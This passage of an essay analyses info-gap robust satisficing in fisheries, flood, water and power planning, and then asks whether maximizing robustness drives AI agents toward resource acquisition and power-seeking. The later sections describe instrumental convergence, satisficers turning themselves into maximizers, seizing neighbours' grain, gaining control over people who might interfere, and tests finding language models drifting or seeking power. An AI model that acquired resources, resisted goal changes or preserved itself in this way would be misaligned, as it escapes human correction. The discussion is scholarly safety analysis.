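Few practical models are simple enough for a formula like this. In *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013) used a simulation with 81 uncertain or adjustable inputs to model sole and plaice in the English Channel. They wanted to know which fishing rules would leave each species' spawning stock in the eastern Channel above 8,000 tonnes at the end of a ten-year run.

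Gasche and colleagues began with info-gap theory but gave up its central step, the search outward from a best estimate. A fisheries model often fails the requirement at its own best estimate, and robustness is then zero even if many other values would be acceptable. They also cite Sniedovich's criticism that the search is local. They therefore varied almost every input by up to 50% in either direction, ran the model on a sample of combinations, and used classification trees to separate the successes from the failures. A classification tree divides the runs repeatedly, each time at the value of one input that best separates the two groups. They called a group of runs robust if at least 99% met the requirement.

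No fishing rule was robust to everything in that range. Biological unknowns, such as the average weight of a fish, affected the stock much more than the rules did. For sole, the trees identified several combinations that were safe:

| Target for fishing mortality | Errors that the sole stock could withstand |
|---|---|
| Near the current target | Fish up to 24% lighter and up to 22% fewer young fish joining the stock |
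| At least 26% lower | Fish up to 18% lighter, up to 37% fewer young fish and a natural death rate up to 10% higher |

With the current target, another safe combination allowed fish to be up to 32% lighter but only 12% fewer young fish. Gasche and colleagues think that shortfalls of more than 22% in young sole are likely, and in that case they suggest a much lower target, although the current rule is good enough at the best estimate. For plaice, the current target was at the edge of the range that the trees classified as safe.

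These percentages aren't robustness values in Ben-Haim's sense. If every input could be wrong by the same percentage, the combinations in the table would guarantee safety for errors of up to 22% under the current target but only 10% under the lower one, although fishing less shouldn't make the stock more fragile. The trees find some safe regions but not the largest one, and Gasche and colleagues accept that some of their limits may be too cautious. Their method is closer to the scenario discovery of Robust Decision Making than to an info-gap analysis, and it addresses the complaint about locality only within the 50% range they chose.

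Flood engineers have kept more of the original theory. They calibrate their models on records that are often scarce and of doubtful quality. In *Info-gap analysis of flood model calibration* (2006), Hine and Hall used info-gap theory to look for flood-management options that could withstand the resulting errors. In a 2007 paper, they compared three engineering designs in an idealised case where both flood frequency and the calculated depths were uncertain.

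Their most developed version is *Information-gap analysis of flood model uncertainties and regional frequency analysis* (Hine and Hall, 2010). It uses a probability distribution to describe how floods vary from year to year and an info-gap model to describe how wrong that distribution may be. Engineers often estimate the distribution by pooling the records of similar rivers, so Hine and Hall based their nested sets on how such rivers cluster in a few summary statistics. They demonstrated the method on the Trent catchment in England and extended it to rivers with no gauges, where engineers depend entirely on records from elsewhere. An energy-bound model covers errors in the flood model itself, and a final example combines both kinds of error in one flood-risk decision.

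This division of labour is sensible, because it keeps the probabilities for which there are data. O'Malley and Vesselinov (2016; abstract in Technion's bibliography *Water Resource Engineering*) made a similar division in their work on choosing a site for storing carbon dioxide underground. They used Bayesian methods for uncertain parameters and info-gap theory for the possibility that the whole model is inadequate. When the horizon of uncertainty is zero, their method becomes an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

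At least one set of potential users had doubts about info-gap analysis. A 2009 report for the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, called it "paradoxical" to rely on Hall and Harvey's assumption that distant futures are less likely, given that the state of the system is severely uncertain (quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*). *Info-gap assessment of cost-effectiveness* (Bokhove, 2025) still proposes using the method to compare the cost-effectiveness of flood protection.

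### Does Robust Decision Making give the same advice?

Analysts use both methods to find options that do acceptably well when the model is wrong, but the methods test options against different futures. If both usually led to the same recommendation, the choice between them would matter less.

Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and four colleagues, including advocates of both methods, made the most direct comparison of info-gap analysis and robust decision making in 2012. They applied each method to four strategies for limiting greenhouse gas emissions, using a modified version of DICE, an economic model of climate change. In their version, the climate could respond abruptly after crossing a threshold, and policymakers could learn about this over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They attribute the differences to the order of the analysis and to how each method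 treats gains and losses and uses imprecise information about probabilities.

They also wrote that both methods summarize trade-offs for people to judge, and that neither gives a strict ranking of decisions. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* objects that this contradicts the info-gap literature, including Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust policy. Both descriptions are partly right, since the theory ranks the strategies only after someone sets the requirement.

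Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the analysis used only 2,662 possible futures. Four strategies therefore produce 10,648 results, few enough for an analyst to check all of them instead of stopping at the first failure near the estimate. Sniedovich couldn't check the results himself because the paper didn't specify the reward function, which came from a computer program described elsewhere.

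The difference between the methods was clearer in a study of London's water supply. Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) used both to compare 20 combinations of new infrastructure in the Thames basin on reliability, cost, energy use and the health of the river. River flows, demand and energy prices were all uncertain. The two methods initially led to different plans. The info-gap analysis summarized how each plan performed in the worst and best conditions at each horizon of uncertainty, while Robust Decision Making also sampled the ordinary conditions in between. The researchers concluded that the details of either method can skew the results towards particular plans, and they advised using the two together.

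If both methods lead to the same choice, planners have some reassurance that it doesn't depend on one way of selecting futures. If the methods lead to different choices, planners know which futures to look at more closely, but they still have to judge how much weight those futures deserve.

Roach and colleagues (2016) compared info-gap theory with a form of robust optimization in a case resembling a water-supply zone in Sussex. The info-gap plans cost more at every target level of robustness. This doesn't show that the extra money would have been wasted, because the info-gap analysis applied a stricter test of robustness. It could also choose only from plans the researchers had specified in advance, while the optimization program could construct its own. A fairer test would give both methods the same set of plans and score them on the same new scenarios.

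Info-gap analysis can also favour different plans from those chosen under existing planning rules. Water companies in England and Wales have allowed for uncertainty by adding a safety margin called headroom, calculated from a single point in an assumed range of errors. Korteling and colleagues (2012) tested plans over a much wider range. When errors were larger than headroom allowed for, some plans that had performed worse than others began to outperform them. This is good evidence that the size of the errors an analyst considers can affect which plan is recommended.

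However, the final advice in that study depended on more than robustness. Larger reservoirs did best on water availability. Combinations of rainwater collection, water reuse, efficiency measures and transfers from other regions became preferable only after Korteling and colleagues added further criteria, which they could have done without info-gap theory.

### A recipe for power systems

Electricity researchers have adopted the theory widely, usually in a standard form. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019) reviewed this work and sorted it by what was uncertain: market prices, generation and demand, or both. The users include retailers that buy power at changing prices and sell it at fixed ones, and large consumers that buy power both under contract and on the market. The most popular info-gap model is the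 envelope-bound model, which lets a forecast be wrong by up to a certain amount at each hour.

The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Treat the forecast as correct and find the cheapest plan.
2. Choose a percentage by which the cost may exceed that minimum.
3. Find the plan that stays within the new budget under the largest forecast error.

*Hybrid energy system optimization integrated with battery storage in radial distribution networks* follows this pattern. The robust plan may cost up to (1 + σ) times as much as the plan that is best under the forecast, where σ is the permitted increase.

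This makes the calculation easy to add to existing software, but it changes what the requirement means. In earlier examples, the grower needed a certain yield to repay a loan. Here the requirement comes from the predicted optimum, and the engineer has to choose σ.

Suppose a factory needs 100 megawatt-hours. The forecast market price is €50 per megawatt-hour, and a supplier offers a fixed price of €55. Buying everything on the market has a predicted cost of €5,000. If σ is 5%, the budget is €5,250. The contract is then too expensive, and the most robust plan is to buy everything on the market, which stays within budget if the price rises by up to 5%. If σ is 10%, the budget is €5,500, and buying everything through the contract stays within it at any market price. A small change in σ therefore moves the factory from full market exposure to none. Unless the factory has a real budget limit,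 the method provides no basis for choosing σ.

The method can also be less novel than it looks. When higher prices always raise the cost, the worst price at horizon h is the forecast plus the largest permitted error. If the robustness is finite and costs change smoothly, the robust plan is the cheapest plan for a forecast raised by that amount, so an engineer who added the same safety margin to the forecast would find the same plan. Info-gap analysis is useful for calculating the margin from the budget, but comparing the robust plan only with the plan for the unadjusted forecast would exaggerate the theory's contribution.

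Power companies also seldom face the kind of ignorance that Ben-Haim uses to justify the theory. They forecast prices and demand every day and can compare each forecast with what happened. They can learn a good deal about ordinary forecast errors from those records, even if the records may not predict a crisis. Some of the work that Majidi and colleagues review already combines info-gap theory with other methods. One retailer model, for instance, uses info-gap theory for wholesale prices and a probabilistic method for rivals' prices.

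Info-gap analysis is still developing in power systems research, as the 2026 work by Xiong and colleagues shows, but the many studies in this field are mainly evidence that the method is convenient. They provide little evidence about decisions for which nobody has a record of past errors.

### Did the decisions turn out better?

The rhino case comes closest to showing what info-gap analysis has achieved in practice, because the result of the original recommendation, captive breeding, is known. According to Regan and colleagues, it failed to increase the number of rhinos, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations. An analysis that favoured a new reserve might therefore seem to have been right.

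The failure of captive breeding doesn't show that info-gap analysis would have led to a better choice. Regan and colleagues did their analysis after they knew about the failure, and the record contains no comparison with what a reserve would have achieved. They suggest that the 1987 analysis may have left out important threats, treated overlapping threats as separate, ignored changes over time or used the wrong numbers. It is also possible that the numbers were right and the rhinos were unlucky. Of these explanations, info-gap theory deals mainly with wrong numbers. On Regan and colleagues' figures, a manager who required more than a 7.1% chance of survival would still have chosen captive breeding.

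The tuberculosis and fisheries studies compare predictions within models, and the London and Sussex studies compare plans in simulations. Neither these studies nor the Los Alamos and power-system calculations provide evidence that a choice made with info-gap theory worked better in practice than the alternative. A simulation can show that a plan meets its requirement under the errors the researchers included, but the theory is supposed to help with errors people don't foresee.

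Some organizations have used info-gap analysis for real plans. EBMUD, a water utility in the San Francisco Bay Area, supplies about 75,000 customers on an island that has no water storage and relies on four vulnerable underwater pipes. In a 2014 paper, Cicala and Irias describe how the utility used the method to compare ways of tunnelling a more reliable connection. They say it improved planning by prompting discussion of how much protection the utility wanted. This is evidence that the method can help people deliberate, although it comes from people who were using it. Only a major earthquake would test the pipeline, and even then nobody would see how the rejected design would have performed.

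The fisheries study would be easier to follow up. Its simulations ran to the end of 2017, so researchers could compare later estimates of the sole stock with the 8,000-tonne requirement. They could also check whether the number and weight of the fish stayed within the margins of error that, according to the study, the stock could withstand. If they did and the stock still fell below 8,000 tonnes, something outside the analysis must have caused the fall. A healthy stock would be weaker evidence, since another fishing rule might have protected it just as well.

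Electricity offers the best chance of a proper test, because companies make similar decisions every day. A researcher could take several years of past forecasts and use each method to choose a plan for every day, based only on what people knew at the time. The methods should include info-gap theory, minimizing expected cost with probabilities estimated from past errors, and adding a fixed safety margin to the forecast. The researcher would compare how often each method's plans exceeded the budget, by how much, and what they cost on average.

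Such a test needs many decisions. Suppose one method exceeds the budget on 5% of days and another on 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,500 days for each method, or roughly four years. Fewer days would be needed if both methods were tested on the same days and tended to fail together. No conservation agency will ever make 1,500 comparable decisions about rhinos. A good result on ordinary electricity prices, meanwhile, wouldn't show that the method works when the estimate is only a guess.

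## Does maximizing robustness bring back unbounded optimization?

The decision makers in most of these studies chose from a short list of plans, so their search for robustness ended once they had compared those plans. Someone who can keep creating new options, such as by building up reserves, may always be able to find a more robust one.

AI safety researchers are interested in agents that stop once an outcome is good enough. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent has a reason to stay in existence if it expects to advance its goal in the future. It also has reasons to prevent anyone from changing that goal and to gather resources. A maximizing agent can usually find a use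 for more resources, but an agent that needs only a good-enough outcome might have less reason to gather them or to resist correction. Robust satisficing seems to offer such an agent.

### Enough yield, but never enough robustness

Robust satisficing gives no extra credit for a yield above the requirement r, but Ben-Haim's rule sets no limit on robustness. In the abstract of a 2012 paper, *Doing Our Best*, in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, he says that people should optimize "robustness rather than performance" under uncertainty.

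Suppose the grower of crop A can also store b tonnes of grain per hectare at no cost. Her worst yield at horizon h, counting the reserves, is 10 + b − 3h. Assume this formula holds at every horizon, so the total can even fall below zero, as it might if a fire destroyed the stores and she had to compensate her neighbours. If she needs 7 tonnes, her robustness is

ĥ = (3 + b) / 3

| Reserves b (tonnes per hectare) | Predicted total | Robustness |
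|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 27 | 37 | 10 |
| 297 | 307 | 100 |

The model predicted more than she needed even with nothing stored, but under this rule no amount of reserves is enough. Every 3 tonnes adds one unit of robustness, however much she already has, so every option has a more robust alternative and there is no best choice. This is an inference from the definition of robustness, not a result that Ben-Haim states.

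A grower who maximized her chance of success would also prefer more reserves, but they would soon add almost nothing to that chance. If the errors are normal, with the error scale as their standard deviation, she falls short about 16% of the time with no reserves. With 27 tonnes, the chance of falling short is less than one in a hundred billion trillion. Going from 27 tonnes to 297 multiplies her robustness by ten but removes practically no risk.

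### When the pressure stops

The grower can stop if some option meets the requirement whatever happens. A real crop can't yield less than zero, so if nothing can damage her stores, 7 tonnes of reserves are always enough. Her robustness is then infinite, and an eighth tonne doesn't increase it.

A known limit on the errors has the same effect if her options can cover it. If the forecast can't be wrong by more than five steps, or 15 tonnes, she needs 12 tonnes of reserves. But the limit may be large. If it were 100 steps, she would need 297 tonnes. Info-gap theory's main advantage over maximin is that nobody has to say how bad things can get, but leaving out that limit also removes one natural point at which to stop increasing robustness.

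Otherwise, she stops when she runs out of options. If her barn holds 30 tonnes, she fills it and has a robustness of 11. But if she can build a second barn, she has another option. A limit works only if the agent can't get round it, which is easier to ensure for a grower with one field than for a very capable AI system.

Costs can also stop her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options can't make the best achievable result worse if the old options keep their value and remain available at no extra cost. It adds that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke responses. The same holds when robustness is the measure, and the grower's choice depends on how those costs enter her model:

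- Suppose storing b tonnes uses up b²/100 tonnes. Robustness is then highest at 50 tonnes of reserves, where it is 9.3, and falls after that.
- Suppose instead that each step of error also spoils a tenth of the reserves. Robustness is then (3 + b)/(3 + 0.1b), which is 1, 5.3 and 9.2 for the reserves in the table. It stays below 10 but never stops rising, so she still has a reason to store more.
- Suppose the only cost is money, and the requirement doesn't mention money. The cost then has no effect. If she adds a budget as another requirement, she stops when she has spent all of it.

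### Settling for enough robustness

An obvious repair is to satisfice on robustness too, accepting any option whose robustness is at least a fixed level h*. If h* is 10, the grower can stop at 27 tonnes of reserves.

But reserves of 297 tonnes, or a million, also pass. She could choose the smallest reserves that pass, but this is a new rule, and it is what prevents hoarding. If she chose at random from everything that passed, she would probably store far more than 27 tonnes.

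*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that face a similar choice. Each agent aims to bring the expected totals of several measures into an acceptable range, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. The designers have to supply those criteria. A robustness cap would also need such criteria, because it only determines which options are robust enough.

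Someone also has to choose h*, which again requires some idea of which errors are likely. If h* is too high, such as 20 when the barn holds 30 tonnes, no option passes, and an agent that searches until one does will never stop. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of learning by trial and error, in which exploration doesn't settle when the satisfaction level is too high.

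A ceiling on performance works better against stockpiling. Suppose the grower's total must stay between 7 and 25 tonnes, perhaps because too much grain attracts rats. With b tonnes in reserve, her robustness is the smaller of (3 + b)/3 and (15 − b)/3. It peaks at 3 when she has 6 tonnes in reserve, so she has no reason to store more.

However, she can still raise her robustness by reducing the error scale. With 6 tonnes of reserves, her robustness is 9/s, where s is the error scale in tonnes. Irrigation that reduced s from 3 to 1 would raise her robustness from 3 to 9, and reducing s to 0.1 would raise it to 90. An agent that gains nothing from larger stockpiles may therefore still gain from tighter control over its surroundings. For an AI system, that could include control over the people who might interfere with it.

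### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about agents that maximize expected utility. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had made 32 and that each one met the specifications, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and no other action is better, the AI never stops. Similarly, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it.

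Bostrom's AI can stop testing if it places even a small value on the resources each test uses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake, and each test removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The first test adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009. If the AI values the resources for each test as much as a 0.05-point increase in the chance of success, it stops after two tests. The grower with free storage, by contrast, gains the same robustness from every 3 tonnes. If she ranks options only by robustness, no drawback that leaves robustness unchanged can outweigh that gain. In this respect, a robustness maximizer can be harder to satisfy than an expected-utility maximizer.

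A deadline would also help. If the AI has to deliver the paperclips by noon and cares about nothing after that, it has no reason to test them in the afternoon. Bostrom also lists conditions under which gathering resources isn't worthwhile, such as when the AI lacks the technology to do it efficiently or when competitors already hold the resources.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some formal support for resource acquisition as a widely shared intermediate goal. But it warns that the argument involves "quite a bit of idealization" by assuming that money, energy or computing power helps an agent achieve any end. The reserves example similarly assumes that storage is free and that stored grain always counts towards the requirement.

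### Would a satisficer make itself a maximizer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong gave another reason to doubt that satisficers are safe. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a target. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argues that an easy way for an AI to reach such a target, if it can modify itself, is to become a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it can be expected to do at least as well. If working out a plan is hard and self-modification is easy, the AI may modify itself instead.

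This shows that becoming a maximizer would be acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it. One reader asked why an agent would change itself if it already expects to reach its target.

Another reader answered with a game show in which a satisficer can reach her target only by turning herself into a maximizer. Sally, the satisficer, has a target of nine paperclips and tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the nine, and her expected total would be 9.

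Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine paperclips without changing herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. Another suggestion was to assign no value to paperclips beyond the ninth. In Armstrong's terms, that makes Sally a maximizer with bounded utility, which might "obsessively count" its paperclips, much as Bostrom's AI does.

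A robust satisficer has a reason not to become an ordinary maximizer, since doing so can reduce her robustness. At a requirement of 5 tonnes, for example, crop B is more robust than crop A, but if the grower left the decision to an assistant who trusted the forecasts and maximized yield, the assistant would plant A.

A grower who accepts any option with robustness above h* could leave the decision to an assistant who maximizes robustness, because if any option passes h*, the most robust one does too. The assistant might then fill every barn. Several of Armstrong's readers raised the same danger, that a satisficer could build a maximizing helper that keeps going after the satisficer is content. A cap on robustness would therefore have to cover whatever the agent builds or delegates to, as well as its own choices. Armstrong's argument concerns expected utility, so extending it to robustness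 is an inference.

### When most goals favour keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies a tendency that doesn't depend on maximizing. In its example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of the six, because a fruit has the highest utility in those four.

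Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer chooses at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it has an even chance of surviving. Averaged over all six, it survives two thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure "retargetable" if, for every goal that leads it to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, at least one rearranged version of that goal leads it to the larger set. If there are always n such versions, with no overlap between them, goals favouring the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to one. They prove this for satisficers and for any other procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of each option. They call this tendency power-seeking because an agent usually has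 to stay active and keep its options open to reach the larger set.

The result undermines the hope that lowering an agent's ambitions would be enough to make it safe. But an agent that ignored its goal and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two thirds of the time, so the example shows where most goals lead but doesn't measure how hard an agent would fight to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. For instance, the results don't apply to decision procedures that aren't retargetable. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much this and similar theorems reveal about whether AI may soon threaten humanity's survival.

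The theorem about expected utility doesn't cover robust satisficing, because ĥ also depends on the info-gap model. Robust satisficing may still be retargetable, since the grower's choice can change if her requirement changes from grain to money or water. Reserves that she can exchange for any of these would increase her robustness for all three requirements, so a robust satisficer would want them whichever requirement it had. Specialized reserves, such as seed for one crop, wouldn't have that effect.

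### How AI systems handle bounded targets

These arguments concern ideal agents, and real AI systems may not behave like them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold a quantity near a target. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add, and the quantity also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model earned one point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference, so a large overshoot lost far more points than it earned. Another version had two independent quantities, each with its own target.

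In many trials the models acted sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. Some began to push a quantity far beyond its target, even though they received the full history of their scores. With a single target, the models could wait when no action was needed, but they had trouble doing so with two. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behavior of a runaway optimizer.

Unlike the grower, whose rule rewards storing more grain, the language models lost points by overshooting. The test suggests that stating a bounded target isn't enough to make a system keep to it. It is weak evidence about current systems, which are far more capable than the two models tested.

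*SysAdmin* (2026) reports a test of more recent models for power-seeking, which included acquiring resources, resisting changes to their goals and preserving themselves. Another language model judged their behaviour and found power-seeking in only 1.82% of cases overall. The researchers still counted 40 confirmed cases. Their method readily detected power-seeking when they explicitly prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so the low rate probably isn't due to an insensitive test. The low rate is evidence that today's models don't routinely seek power, but neither study tested an agent that maximizes info-gap robustness.

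### Plans that depend on the model being right

Maximizing robustness can also discourage extreme plans, because a large error scale can outweigh a better prediction, as it did for crop A. A plan can look exceptionally good when the model leaves something out, and a more remarkable prediction may depend more on details that nobody has checked. Worst-case evaluation penalizes such a plan if its error scale reflects that dependence.

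The same penalty could restrain an agent from seizing power. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt would arouse opposition, and modest demands would be more likely to succeed. Suppose the grower could gain 27 tonnes by seizing her neighbours' grain, or store 6 tonnes of her own. She needs 7 tonnes in total, and her neighbours might retaliate:

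| Plan | Predicted total | Error scale | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 6 tonnes of her own | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Seize 27 tonnes, with retaliation in the model | 37 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Seize 27 tonnes, with only crop errors in the model | 37 | 3 | 10 |

Robust satisficing favours the modest plan if the info-gap model includes retaliation, but favours theft if the model covers only errors in the crop forecast. Even with retaliation in the model, the grower objects to theft only because it is risky, and she would lose that reason if she became strong enough that her neighbours couldn't retaliate.

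### Searching for the highest robustness

A wide search brings another problem, because robustness depends on error scales that people estimated or guessed. If the grower underestimates a crop's error scale, she overestimates its robustness. The more crops she compares, the more likely it is that she underestimated the error scale of the crop that looks most robust. This is similar to the optimizer's curse, except that the overestimate comes from the error scale instead of the forecast.

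Suppose every crop in a large catalogue has a true robustness of 1, in the sense that this is what she would calculate with the correct error scale. Her guesses at the scales are as likely to be too low as too high, and about a third of them are wrong by more than a factor of 1.65. (The logarithms of these factors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5.)

| Crops compared | Typical robustness of the apparent winner | True robustness |
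|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | 1 |

The search can also lead her to a worse crop. Suppose crop B, whose error scale she knows well, has a true robustness of 3. The chance that at least one alternative looks better than B is about 13% with ten poorly understood alternatives and close to 100% with 1,000. If yields are normally distributed around the forecasts, switching from B to one of these alternatives lowers her chance of success from 99.9% to 84%.

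A cap on robustness doesn't solve this problem. If the grower accepts any crop with a calculated robustness of at least 3, B passes, but so do about 14 of the 1,000 others. A random choice among them would almost always be poor. She would do better to choose the crop she understands best of those that pass, or to compare fewer crops.

Two papers on AI reach related conclusions about limiting optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. It proves that such an agent, if capable enough, causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. If its capabilities are limited enough, however, the agent can do better than people do today even with an imperfect proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting how strongly general-purpose AI systems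 optimize, partly because nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will stop working.

Neither work is about info-gap theory, but robustness calculated from guessed error scales is also a proxy. The grower could find the point at which her search became harmful only because the example specified how wrong her guesses were. In practice, she could re-estimate the apparent winner's error scale from new evidence before planting it. If the winner were one of the poor crops, its calculated robustness would typically fall back to about 1, however high it had been at first.
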